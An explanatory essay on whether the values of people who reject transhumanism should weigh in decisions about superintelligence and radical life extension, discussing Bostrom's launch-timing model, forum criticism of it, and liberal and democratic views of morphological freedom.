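# Weighing the values of people who reject transhumanism in plans for radical technology

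## The question and the people it concerns

Transhumanism is the view that technology should help willing people overcome basic human limits such as ageing, disease and fixed mental capacity. Many people do not share this view. Some do not want to live for centuries, some dislike the idea of a world remade by machines smarter than they are, and some think such changes are wrong for anyone. Whether their views should shape decisions about technology that would alter everyone's life is a question for ethics and political philosophy. A reader asked this question plainly in 2026, in response to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

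In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when it would be best to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He took a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On his simplest assumptions, success would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400, so an immediate launch would increase life expectancy if the risk of everyone dying were below about 97 per cent.

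A reader commented on the LessWrong discussion forum's copy of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that many people do not share transhumanist views. The reader had in mind religious believers, but also educated, less religious people who bring up Prometheus, Icarus, the Tower of Babel and Frankenstein. Most of them want humanity to survive, the reader wrote, but superintelligence and biological immortality (freedom from death by ageing) can be "an absolute repellent" to them, possibly almost as unwelcome as the end of humanity. Should someone who reasons as Bostrom does take a committed transhumanist's preferences as the reference, or also count these people's preferences, whatever he personally thinks of them?

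The reader had only personal experience to suggest how many such people there are. The question still matters, because Bostrom's simplest model includes years of life but nobody's stated preference for or against living longer. A person who would refuse the additional 1,360 years is still counted as gaining them. A committed transhumanist is unlikely to notice the omission, since he wants the extra years. Another commenter in the thread similarly complained that Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery but leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and that he was working out one component of a possible larger view.

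The reader's request was also modest, because people's preferences can count and still be outweighed by other considerations. A consent condition, which would let a technology go ahead only with wide public agreement, would give the same people something close to a veto. One can accept that their preferences count without accepting a consent condition.

### The terms and where they come from

Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, put the word "transhumanism" into circulation in 1957. In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety", as only scattered individuals had done before. He proposed mild methods: education, techniques of spiritual development, a better social environment and a policy on population growth. He was less mild about consent, and compared man to someone suddenly made managing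 director of the business of evolution without being asked, who "can't refuse the job".

The organised movement came a generation later. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988, and Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 (Bostrom 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*). In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition, under which transhumanists seek to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. By then the emphasis had moved from the species to the individual. According to the abstract of *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, transhumanists want enhancement to be widely available, individuals to have broad discretion over which enhancements they use, and parents normally to have the right to choose enhancements for their future children.

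That shift changes what people might object to. Someone who dreads Huxley's project for the whole species may not object to a neighbour's private treatment, but knowing that the treatment is voluntary will not reassure someone who thinks it is wrong.

Bioconservatism is the organised intellectual position that people should not use technology to alter human nature. According to the same abstract, which comes from the other side of the dispute, bioconservatives include Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Bill McKibben, and often argue for broad bans. Anna Lewis (2019), a systems biologist who turned to ethics, recalls that two of the best-known attacks date from 2004, when Fukuyama called transhumanism "the world's most dangerous idea" and the political philosopher Michael Sandel published *The Case Against Perfection*.

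Transhumanists and bioconservatives are both small groups, and most people belong to neither. Bostrom put the World Transhumanist Association's membership at about 3,000 in 2005, and the best-known bioconservatives are a handful of authors. "Non-transhumanist" therefore covers anyone who does not hold the transhumanist view, whether indifferent, wary or opposed, and "opponent" is best kept for those who think the changes transhumanists want are wrong.

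People who reject transhumanism are reacting to radical technology, meaning technology that would change the basic conditions of human life. Examples include superintelligence, radical life extension, heritable enhancement (improvements that pass to a person's descendants) and mind uploading, in which a computer would run a detailed copy of a scanned brain. Bostrom distinguishes these from nearer and more modest technologies, such as memory drugs, prosthetics and the genetic screening of embryos. A person can welcome all of the modest technologies and still reject the radical ones.

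### Who the non-transhumanists are

Religious believers often already have a non-medical account of unending life. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis says Christianity offers a share in the life of Christ, "which always existed and always will exist". A believer who thinks this may see a body that never ages as a poor substitute, or as irrelevant. But religious belief does not by itself determine whether someone rejects transhumanism. *Julian Huxley on Human Potential*, a page of a Mormon transhumanist website, pairs the Lewis passage with Huxley's words about the species transcending itself. Medieval theologians were similarly divided over alchemy, which some practitioners used to seek a cure for every disease. Bostrom writes that some scholastics thought alchemy ungodly, while Albertus Magnus and Thomas Aquinas defended it.

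Secular defenders of dignity would object that a person who treats himself as material to redesign may get everything he designs and still lose what made him worthy of respect. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai to make a similar point. Kolnai thought that dignity is "crowded out" when people succeed in making a world for their own use.

Other people are attached to the normal human life cycle and speak of it more often with affection than with alarm. Lichdar, a commenter on LessWrong, writes, "I want to die so my biological children can replace me," and finds something beautiful in this arrangement. Lichdar once identified with transhumanism to a significant extent, so the preference can't be due to unfamiliarity with the idea. Lichdar also claims to speak for most of the planet, but gives no evidence.

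People who distrust hubris hold, in Bostrom's summary, "that some ambitions are off‐limits and will backfire if pursued." They would say that we do not understand ourselves well enough to improve on what we are. Anna Lewis gives the example of gardeners who bred roses for their looks, many of whom did not realise that they could lose the scent until it had gone. A society that bred people to feel less anger might similarly find that it had reduced their capacity for love. A long run of safe results would be evidence against the prediction that such ambitions will backfire, but people could still hold the moral view that they are off limits.

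Then there are people who have never considered the matter. They have other things to think about, such as rent, a sick parent, or a daughter's exams. They are easy to leave out because they have written nothing on the subject, and easy to misdescribe because people asked about something for the first time may say whatever comes to mind. Enthusiasts are poorly placed to imagine them. Anna Lewis reports a conversation in San Francisco with a man who said he could not understand how anyone could argue against transhumanism. She says she found little except disdain for it on the American East Coast.

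These groups overlap, and plenty of people belong to several of them at once.

### Preferences, feelings and moral claims

Suppose Ruth, who is 50, doesn't want to live for 1,000 years or to live in a society of people who do. She might mean that she would rather not, that the idea revolts her, or that it would be wrong. People mix these together in conversation, and Ruth may well mean all three, but each requires a different response from whoever has to decide.

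If Ruth has a preference, it has a strength, and someone can in principle weigh it against other people's preferences or offer her something in return. It may also rest on a mistake. She might be picturing 900 years of frailty, and change her mind on learning that the treatment would keep her body as fit as a healthy 20-year-old's. Philosophers therefore distinguish a person's stated preference from her extrapolated preference, which is what she would want if she were better informed and had reflected more. Ruth's extrapolated preference might still match her stated one. Lichdar's case suggests that people can know the transhumanist vision well and still decline it.

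Repugnance is harder to classify. It is unpleasant for Ruth, so it belongs in any account of how the change affects her, though it may fade as she gets used to the change. It may also be evidence that she has noticed something wrong before she can say what it is. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane gave a reason to doubt such evidence. He wrote, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, that nearly every biological invention has struck people who had never heard of it as "indecent and unnatural". If people react this way to nearly every invention, their repugnance is weak evidence against any particular one.

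But Bostrom's own history of transhumanism includes a case where repugnance was justified. Authorities in the United States forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and many educated progressives favoured improving the human stock. After the Holocaust, most people developed what Bostrom describes as an instinctive revulsion at ideas that seemed at all associated with Nazism. A person who felt that revulsion at eugenics in 1920 would have been right, well before the experts. Repugnance is therefore a reason to look for a wrong, though we may not find one.

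A moral claim differs from both. If Ruth says that it is *wrong* for people to live 1,000 years, she is making a claim about what anyone may do, and the strength of her feelings does not determine whether it is true. Compensating her does not answer the claim, and neither does predicting that she will change her mind. A person with a mere preference can accept a future change in her tastes, since the new tastes will then be the ones to satisfy, but a person with a moral objection may regard that change as part of the damage. A planner who treats Ruth's moral claim as one more preference has therefore misunderstood her. It is just as easy to make the opposite error of presenting a distaste as a principle and so claiming more weight for it than it deserves.

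### One's own life, the shared world and other people

What Ruth's objection is about matters as much as its form.

The first part of Ruth's objection concerns her own life. She does not want the treatment, and she wants to grow old and die at roughly the age her mother did. Others can respect this simply by not forcing the treatment on her. She needs an opt-out, an arrangement under which a person or community can decline a technology and keep its way of life. If her objection stopped there, few people would dispute it. Most transhumanists would not, which is why they speak of "those who want it."

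But Ruth, having declined the treatment, still has to live in the society it creates. Suppose that nearly everyone around her accepts it. The senior posts in her profession stay with the same people for centuries, couples put off children because there is no hurry, and her friends make plans that run past her death. Her complaint is now about her own circumstances, though these consist almost entirely of other people's choices. Anna Lewis gives a small present-day example from competitive cycling, where riders who took drugs sometimes seriously damaged the chances of those who refused. The commenter who criticised Bostrom's surgery comparison raised a similar concern, listing among ordinary people's wishes the wish "to live in a world which they understand". Nobody can grant Ruth that wish privately, because it requires either that the society around her change less or that she live apart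 from it with enough like-minded people.

Ruth would still rather people did not live for 1,000 years, even if they were on another continent or planet and she would never meet one or feel any effect of their existence. This is an external preference, meaning a preference about how other people live or what they receive rather than about one's own life. It looks weak against the preference of the stranger whose life it is. But if Ruth is making a moral claim, it cannot be dismissed as none of her business, because people make moral claims about distant strangers all the time, such as that no one should keep slaves. Her claim has to be judged by the argument she can give for it.

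People differ in which of these things they reject, and a single label hides the differences. Lichdar accepts their own death, does not mind research into life extension for others, and is much more willing to see people enhance their biology than to see digital minds replace them. But Lichdar firmly refuses a world without biological life and the love that Lichdar thinks depends on it, and would rather die than have one. A personal exemption would not meet this objection, because it concerns the world everyone shares, but it might satisfy someone who merely dislikes the thought of being 900.

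There are four views on which of Ruth's objections should count, and how much. Some people judge by welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. They would follow Ruth's wishes only as far as doing so makes lives go better, and would sometimes act against them. Others would let each person choose, protecting Ruth's refusal and her neighbour's acceptance equally. A third group thinks certain changes to human life should not happen even if everyone concerned has asked for them. A fourth would divide the future between ways of life, giving Ruth's kind of society and the long-lived kind each a place, or a share of the world's resources, so that both can continue.

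## The view that welfare should decide, even against stated wishes

On this view, whoever decides about radical technology should ask what would make Ruth's life go better for her, and should treat her stated wishes as evidence about that. They are usually good evidence, since she knows her own life better than a planner does, but other evidence can outweigh them. A man in a burning building may shout at the firefighters to leave him because he believes the stairs have collapsed. If the stairs are sound, the firefighters should carry him out anyway.

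The case for treating Ruth in the same way begins with the number of deaths, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If a technology would prevent most of these deaths, and the people it repels delayed it by one year, their relief would have to be worth tens of millions of lives to justify the delay. Most of those who died in the meantime would be old or ill. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch of superintelligence and more to gain, so a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should accept less delay than one who weighs everyone's welfare equally.

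Ruth's reluctance might also rest on something she would not want to defend. She might be mistaken, as in her picture of 900 years of frailty. She might be reluctant out of habit, since she has always expected to die in her eighties and has planned accordingly. Or she might be resigned, since people often find reasons not to want what they cannot have, and nobody has ever been able to escape ageing. In his 2005 story *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom imagined a kingdom that sends ten thousand people a day to feed a dragon, while respected thinkers explain why a limited life is a blessing.

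Explaining how someone came to have a wish does not show that the wish is mistaken, though. A woman may have learned to love her home town because she couldn't afford to leave, but she still loves it. If she comes into money and stays, a planner who moved her to the coast for her own good would be making a mistake.

How far a planner can go against Ruth's wishes also depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasant experience, Ruth can be wrong about her own welfare by mispredicting how she will feel. If it means having certain good things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, she can be wrong about whether more years would bring her more of them. But some philosophers think a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants from it. On their view, an informed wish to die at 85 is part of what makes dying at 85 good for Ruth, and a planner who overrides the wish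 makes her worse off. A planner can therefore justify overriding an informed wish for Ruth's own sake only if her welfare doesn't depend wholly on what she wants.

### The model

Bostrom's paper quantifies the case for launching superintelligence. His simplest model compares launching it immediately with never launching it. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, because average remaining life is one divided by the yearly risk.

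Call the yearly risk of death before the launch m₀ and the yearly risk after a successful launch m₁. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after, both of them positive, and let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Without a launch, a person can expect q₀/m₀ of quality-adjusted life. With one, she can expect (1 − x) · q₁/m₁. The launch gives her more if

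x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀).

If a year of life is equally good before and after the launch, only the number of years matters. Forty years is 1/35 of 1,400, so the threshold is 1 − 1/35, or about 97 per cent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent. If life is equally good but the launch adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

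Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The rest of the paper refines the model. In one version, the launch can wait while researchers make it safer, but some people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. Adding a mild reluctance to gamble with one's remaining life, at a level typical of studies in health economics, raises it to 8.4 years.

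In another version of the model, safety work speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. In every version, everyone in the model wants the additional years, whereas some real people do not.

### One reluctant person

Bostrom does not run the model for someone like Ruth, so the figures below are not his, but they come directly from his formulas. In this example, Ruth has the average 40 years left to live, and her dislike of the new world lowers q₁, the quality of a year after the launch.

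If she would live 1,400 years after the launch, her dislike hardly matters. She would be right to refuse a risk-free launch only if a year after it were worth less than 1/35 of a year now, because 1,400 such years would then be worth less than her present 40. In the model, she still gains from a launch with a 94 per cent chance of killing her if she would find the later years half as good as her present ones, and from one with a chance of up to 71 per cent if she would find them a tenth as good.

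Suppose instead that only 20 extra years count, perhaps because medicine achieves less than Bostrom assumes. Ruth's threshold is then 33 per cent if the years are as good as her present ones. If all 60 of her remaining years are half as good, they are worth 30 present years to her, which is less than the 40 she already has, so she should refuse even a perfectly safe launch.

Discounting also makes Ruth's dislike matter more, even when all 1,400 years count. At 3 per cent a year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. Ruth now loses from a perfectly safe launch if a year after it is worth less than about 56 per cent of a year now, which is only a moderate dislike. So the conclusion that reluctance barely matters depends on counting a year in the distant future as equal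 to next year. Many philosophers think it is irrational to care less about one's own later years merely because they are later. But Ruth isn't obviously making a mistake if she cares little about the year 3300.

A lower quality weight also leaves out much of what Ruth might mean. It can reflect that she would find the new society lonely or strange, but not her moral claim that nobody should live for 1,000 years.

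### Whether seventy years are enough

Ruth might say that she doesn't object to the quality of the extra years, but that a life of normal length is enough. Bostrom discusses a similar position, which he calls the "full cup". It holds that dying before about seventy is bad for a person, but that living much longer does not leave her significantly better off, because her life is already full. He distinguishes it from the view in medical ethics that everyone deserves "fair innings", meaning a normal share of years. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably rise to 500, but a life would still be full at about seventy on the full cup view.

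Accepting the full-cup position would make the best launch date significantly later. Success would be worth less, because much of its value lay in very long lives, though improvements in quality of life would still count. An early launch would also risk depriving the young of the years that do matter, which the old have already had. A planner who gives priority to the worst off would therefore pay more attention to the young, who have time to wait for a safer launch.

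Bostrom rejects the position because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness, loneliness, pain, dependence and deaths of friends that usually come with it. He asks why another year should lose its value for a healthy 90-year-old who still has her friends and family and much to look forward to, merely because she was born more than seventy years ago.

Bostrom adds that even under present conditions many old people put a high value on staying alive. He reports that Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf systematically underestimated the patients' unwillingness to give up time. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

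This is good evidence against a healthy 50-year-old's certainty that she won't want to go on living at 85, but weaker evidence about living for 1,000 years. The patients were judging the next year of their lives, and someone can want another year every time she is asked while still thinking that her life as a whole should end and make room for others. Lichdar's wish for children to take their parents' place is of this sort, and good health doesn't answer it. Bostrom's use of the study is also awkward. He sensibly trusts the patients because they know first-hand what being old is like, but this implies that stated preferences are good evidence when they come from people with the relevant experience. Nobody has yet been 900, so neither Ruth nor the person who wants to overrule her can claim that authority.

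### The argument on the forum

The commenter who complained about Bostrom's surgery comparison was Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher. He listed people's wishes to live in a world they understand, for their children to have happy lives, and for the world not to end, none of which are included in a count of quality-adjusted years.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and considered each in turn. Concern for one's children favours a later launch and concern for one's parents favours an earlier one, and he suggested that the two roughly cancel out. He held that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside. He thought AI could do a great deal to satisfy the wish to live in a world one understands, by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing people's minds. He also pointed out that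 most people already don't understand most technology, and that even the highly educated have no theory of quantum gravity.

He is right that people already live among things they can't explain. Ruth doesn't understand her telephone, and it doesn't trouble her, so this wish can't be a demand for complete understanding. But he assumes that more explanation would satisfy it. She might want to go on knowing what a career is, roughly when people marry, and what she can expect of a man of 60. An AI could explain a society in which none of this holds, and she would still have lost the one she knew how to live in. Offering her an enhanced mind so that she can follow the new society gives her one of the things she wanted to avoid.

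Kulveit added that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and so lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Bostrom's patient has severe heart disease. Surgery may kill him, while waiting exposes him to a small daily risk that accumulates, and the right choice depends partly on his attitude to risk and how much he cares about later years. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help him make it. He wrote that one can also work out the trade-offs for AI without taking a view on who ought to decide, and that in practice the decision will probably come out of processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

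This answers the charge as far as the calculation goes, since a surgeon can estimate the odds of an operation without performing it. But a patient who hears the odds can refuse the operation. If a company or a government launches superintelligence, everyone faces the outcome, including people who heard the odds and refused. The comparison therefore fails at the decision to launch, which is where Ruth's reluctance would have made a difference. Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper informally in favour of acceleration, whatever its disclaimers. Bostrom said that this was plausible.

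Other commenters disagreed over whether counting people's preferences instead of their welfare would change the result. One argued that living people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis done on their behalf should count extinction as a loss beyond their own deaths. Another thought the two methods would give largely the same result, because most people care far more about themselves and their families than about distant descendants. He cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues whose participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Birth rates seem weak evidence for this, since a couple may have only one child because housing is expensive and still want humanity to continue. If people do want that, counting the wish would lower the risk worth taking under the model, and a stronger wish would lower it more.

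A commenter raised a more uncomfortable case, based on a footnote that allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gives the other 3 per cent a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the simple model favours it. Almost everyone would call it monstrous. Yet the commenter argued that it seems better in one way than a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants and continue humanity. If so, anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should think the original gamble is worse than the certain death of 97 per cent.

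Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains are distributed and the declining value of additional years. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technology to progress, even where the numbers are the same. Some egalitarians also object to a fair lottery because it gives people equal chances but leaves them with very unequal lives.

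The commenter accepted the first point and pressed the objection against the later models. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, the best time to launch in the version with safety progress is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. A launch that was certain to kill 32 per cent of people would be an atrocity too. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing applies here, but it comes from outside the model and is not a claim about welfare. Someone who relies on it has conceded that the way people come to suffer losses matters as well as the size of those losses, and it is then hard to see why people's refusal to take part should not matter too.

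In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes the broader criticism that most of the paper's analysis concerns people's well-being and leaves out their preferences, except their preference for well-being itself. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000, would respond with incredulity rather than a figure of 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. A defender might answer that people are confused about what they really want, which Haggstrom calls paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes this kind, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

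Haggstrom's imagined question does not separate refusing the risk from refusing the long life. A person who would not accept a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death may still want to live for 1,000 years if she could do so safely. He also has no survey to support his guess. His point about consent is stronger. Bostrom's paper considers many variables that bear on when to launch, but not whether people have agreed to the launch. Haggstrom sees the restriction to a person-affecting view as a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others will act on. That seems harsh, since philosophers often work out what a view implies without holding it, but the disclaimer does not address consent.

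### Status quo bias and the reversal test

The suspicion that reluctance is mere habit can be stated more precisely as a suspicion of status quo bias, a preference for an option merely because it is the existing one. The bias appears even in trivial choices. Students given either a mug or a chocolate bar mostly decline to swap it for the other. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect the same bias in ethical judgements.

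Their test applies to anything that could increase or decrease. Someone who thinks an increase would have bad consequences overall is asked whether a decrease would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is about the best available, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect that she favours the present level only because it is the present one.

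Bostrom and Ord were mainly concerned with enhancing intelligence, but their test also fits lifespan well. Ruth thinks it would be bad if people lived in good health to 160, and also bad if they died at 40. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best lifespan for human beings were about 80, the length that biology and twentieth-century medicine happened to produce. Appealing to evolution doesn't help her case much, because evolution favours bodies that leave descendants, whether or not people live as long as would be good for them.

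She might answer that people have built careers, marriages and pensions around current lifespans, so a large change in either direction would do damage. The test allows for this legitimate explanation. But the damage would be largely temporary, while the benefit would continue for as long as people lived longer.

Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who give answers of this kind, which might be adapted to lifespan as follows. A pollutant is about to shorten everyone's life by 20 years, and doctors find a treatment that exactly makes up the loss. Ruth would surely want people to have it. Decades later the pollutant disappears, and anyone who keeps taking the treatment will live 20 years longer than people do today. If Ruth says the doctors should not withdraw it, she has accepted the longer lives she originally opposed, and her opposition begins to look like a preference for leaving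 things as they are.

The best reply is that attachment to what exists is not always a bias. A father would not want to swap his daughter for a cleverer child or a less clever one, though he doesn't believe her intelligence is ideal. He loves her, and neither of the others would be her. Ruth may similarly value the human life cycle as something good that exists and that she belongs to, without thinking it is the best possible cycle. The second test doesn't defeat this reply. She may refuse to withdraw the treatment because she thinks it wrong to take healthy years from people who have them, which doesn't commit her to thinking the world should have set out to provide them.

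The reply is limited because attachment usually gives someone a stronger reason to keep a thing for herself than to keep other people from changing theirs. The father may refuse to exchange his own daughter, but his love for her doesn't settle what other parents should do about tutoring. The test also still applies to predictions. If Ruth says that lives of 160 years would be boring, or would make people careless of one another, she has to explain why lives of 80 years are not already too long by the same standard. The test is least useful against a claim that such changes are wrong whatever their results, because it concerns only consequences.

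### Correcting an error and overriding a value

Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences need not match their narrow self-interest, for several reasons. People may have different beliefs about how risky superintelligence is or how good life after it would be. They may misunderstand their own interests, or say what their neighbours expect to hear. But a grandmother may also want a later launch for her grandchild's sake, and some people care about generations not yet born. Unlike a false belief, such concern for others is not an error, though it too can separate what people say they want from what would benefit them. A planner therefore cannot conclude from the gap alone that someone is mistaken.

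In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. This corrects his mistake and serves a wish he already has. Holding him back would be different if he knew the bridge was dangerous and had decided to cross it. Telling Ruth that the extra years would not be frail ones also corrects a mistake, and it leaves the decision with her.

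Even a planner who cares only about welfare should hesitate more before overruling a woman who refuses life extension on principle than one who refuses it because of a false fear. A strict believer in welfare may doubt that the difference matters, since both women lose the same healthy centuries if they die at 85. But their refusals are different evidence about what those centuries would have been worth to them. The frightened woman is refusing a life that nobody offered her, so her refusal is weak evidence about how her actual life would go. The other woman understood the offer and turned it down, which is some reason to think that the additional years would suit her badly.

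In harder cases, nobody can tell an error from a value beforehand. Ruth has never been healthy at 200, and she may be wrong about how it would feel in a way that reading about it could not correct. If the treatment is private and she can stop it, she could try it for twenty years. The launch of a superintelligence offers no such trial, so someone has to judge in advance whether her reluctance is a mistake. Attributing every refusal that persists once people know the facts to habit or resignation would mean that no refusal could count as considered. An opponent could use the same method to attribute every transhumanist's hopes to a fear of death.

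Lichdar, the former sympathiser with transhumanism, is a useful check on this temptation. Telling Lichdar that the extra centuries would be healthy would not correct a mistake. Someone who pressed those years on Lichdar anyway would be acting on a different view of what makes a life good, and would have to defend that view with something other than life expectancy figures.

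## The view that each person should decide for themselves

A liberal transhumanist thinks Lichdar may refuse the extra centuries, and a neighbour may accept them, for any reason or none. On this view, an opponent's wishes determine what happens in their own life but carry no weight over anyone else's. Nobody has to find out whether Ruth refuses because of a mistake or because of her values, since she may refuse either way. But her wish that other people not live for 1,000 years doesn't count, however strongly she feels it.

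### The right to change and the right to refuse

Transhumanists call this right morphological freedom. Max More may have coined the term in 1993. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), he defined it that year as the ability to reshape one's body "at will" with technology, from surgery to mind uploading. The definition doesn't mention people who would rather stay as they are. Elsewhere, More lists "a parallel respect for others" among the values of self-direction, and he reports that transhumanists of all political views support personal choice in changing oneself.

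Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher trained in computational neuroscience, treats the ability to change one's body as a right with two sides. In *Morphological Freedom* (2013), which began as a 2001 talk in Berlin, he derives it from more basic rights. People have a right to life and a right to seek happiness, and both require freedom of action, since people disagree about what happiness is and how to reach it. Anyone who can threaten a person's body can make her do what he wants, so her freedom requires a right to her own body. If her happiness depends on changing that body, whether by dyeing her hair or by changing her sex, her freedom must include making the change.

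A bioconservative would dispute the last step. One can believe that nobody may touch Ruth's body against her will and still deny that she may do whatever she likes with it. But Ruth's right to refuse doesn't depend on that step. It follows from the part of the argument that most people already accept.

The right is a negative one, so other people must not interfere but need not help. Sandberg writes that if he wants green skin, that is his own problem. His paper *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* restates the right in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms. Each person has a liberty to modify her body or leave it alone, and a claim on everyone else not to stop her or force her.

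Sandberg also argues that people who fear these technologies have the most reason to want this right. He imagines a health official who can cure a disability and wants to save the cost of supporting people who live with it. Many of them would welcome the cure, but others have spent years building a life and a sense of themselves around the disability, and would see compulsory treatment as an attack on their dignity. A ban on forced treatment would not fully protect them, because the official could still denounce them as irresponsible for wasting public money. Sandberg thinks they also need a recognised right to have a different body.

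He also argues that laws based only on fear of a technology lose support as the technology becomes familiar, while a law that protects both people who want the technology and people who don't keeps its defenders. He may be too hopeful. Motorists defend their right to drive without doing much for pedestrians, and people who want a treatment could likewise defend their access to it and forget those who refuse it.

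*The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), gives refusal less attention. More and Bostrom were among its 22 original authors, and the board of Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association, adopted a revised version in 2009. Its eighth and final point favours "wide personal choice" over how individuals enable their lives, including through life extension, cryonics (preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) and reproductive technologies. The Declaration contains no explicit right to refuse, but its sixth point calls for respect for autonomy and individual rights, from which such a right presumably follows.

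The gap would matter if transhumanists came to see enhancement as a duty. More's principles include "perpetual progress" for individuals, organisations and the species, and someone who cares a great deal about the species may lose patience with individuals who hold it back. Sandberg notices this danger. If people have a duty to move humanity towards a posthuman future, a hesitant person fails in that duty, and society no longer has a reason to leave the choice open. The equal right to refuse is therefore secure only among transhumanists who value enhancement for those who want it.

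### The democratic version

James Hughes, a bioethicist at Trinity College in Connecticut, accepts individual choice but thinks it needs a strong state. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) grants that libertarian transhumanists have a good answer to the fear of totalitarian uses of biotechnology, since individuals in a liberal society choose whether to adopt it. But he thinks they have no answer to the fear that the rich will buy healthier, cleverer and longer-lived children. He wants governments to test enhancements for safety and pay for them through national health insurance.

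The state Hughes proposes would also protect people who modify themselves. Some libertarians expect to defend themselves with good weapons and superior reflexes, but Hughes points out that they would be badly outnumbered. In an interview with Roux, he argues that democracy requires strong guarantees of civil liberties and minority rights. Those guarantees should cover Ruth too if most people one day live for centuries.

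Hughes is much less sympathetic to her wishes about other people. He expects posthumans to threaten unenhanced people in the way that gay rights threatened homophobes. This comparison treats the opponents' distress as a prejudice that a decent society learns to ignore. *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (Hughes 2009) draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that progressives are moved by concerns about harm and justice, while conservatives also have moral intuitions about authority, loyalty and purity. Hughes sides with the progressives. He thinks regulation and public health care can satisfy critics who worry about safety and fairness, but that a common programme with critics who revere human uniqueness is unlikely. Haidt's findings don't show which intuitions are correct, so Hughes needs a separate argument for siding with the progressives.

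Refusers would also have to accept more under the democratic version than under Sandberg's. Ruth would pay taxes towards treatments she thinks are wrong. She might also wonder how secure her right to refuse is. The abstract of Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg* raises the question of which technologies should be mandatory, voluntary or forbidden. *Technoprogressive Policies for the 21st Century*, an outline from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, includes an entry that ranges from enhancements to be banned to "obligations to enhance". Both treat compulsion as a matter for discussion, though neither proposes it.

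### A believer's distress

Martin, a hypothetical objector, believes that God sets the length of a human life. He has declined a life-extending treatment, and nobody has troubled him about it. His neighbour Helen accepted it and is now 240 and in excellent health. She is quiet and pays her taxes, but the thought of her and millions like her makes Martin miserable, and he sleeps badly. Is his misery even a small reason to stop Helen from having the treatment?

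John Stuart Mill would say that it isn't. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. He foresaw complaints like Martin's, and describes a religious bigot who, when told that he disregards other people's feelings, replies that they disregard *his* by persisting in their abominable worship. Mill thought the bigot's feelings and the worshippers' were no more comparable than a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it.

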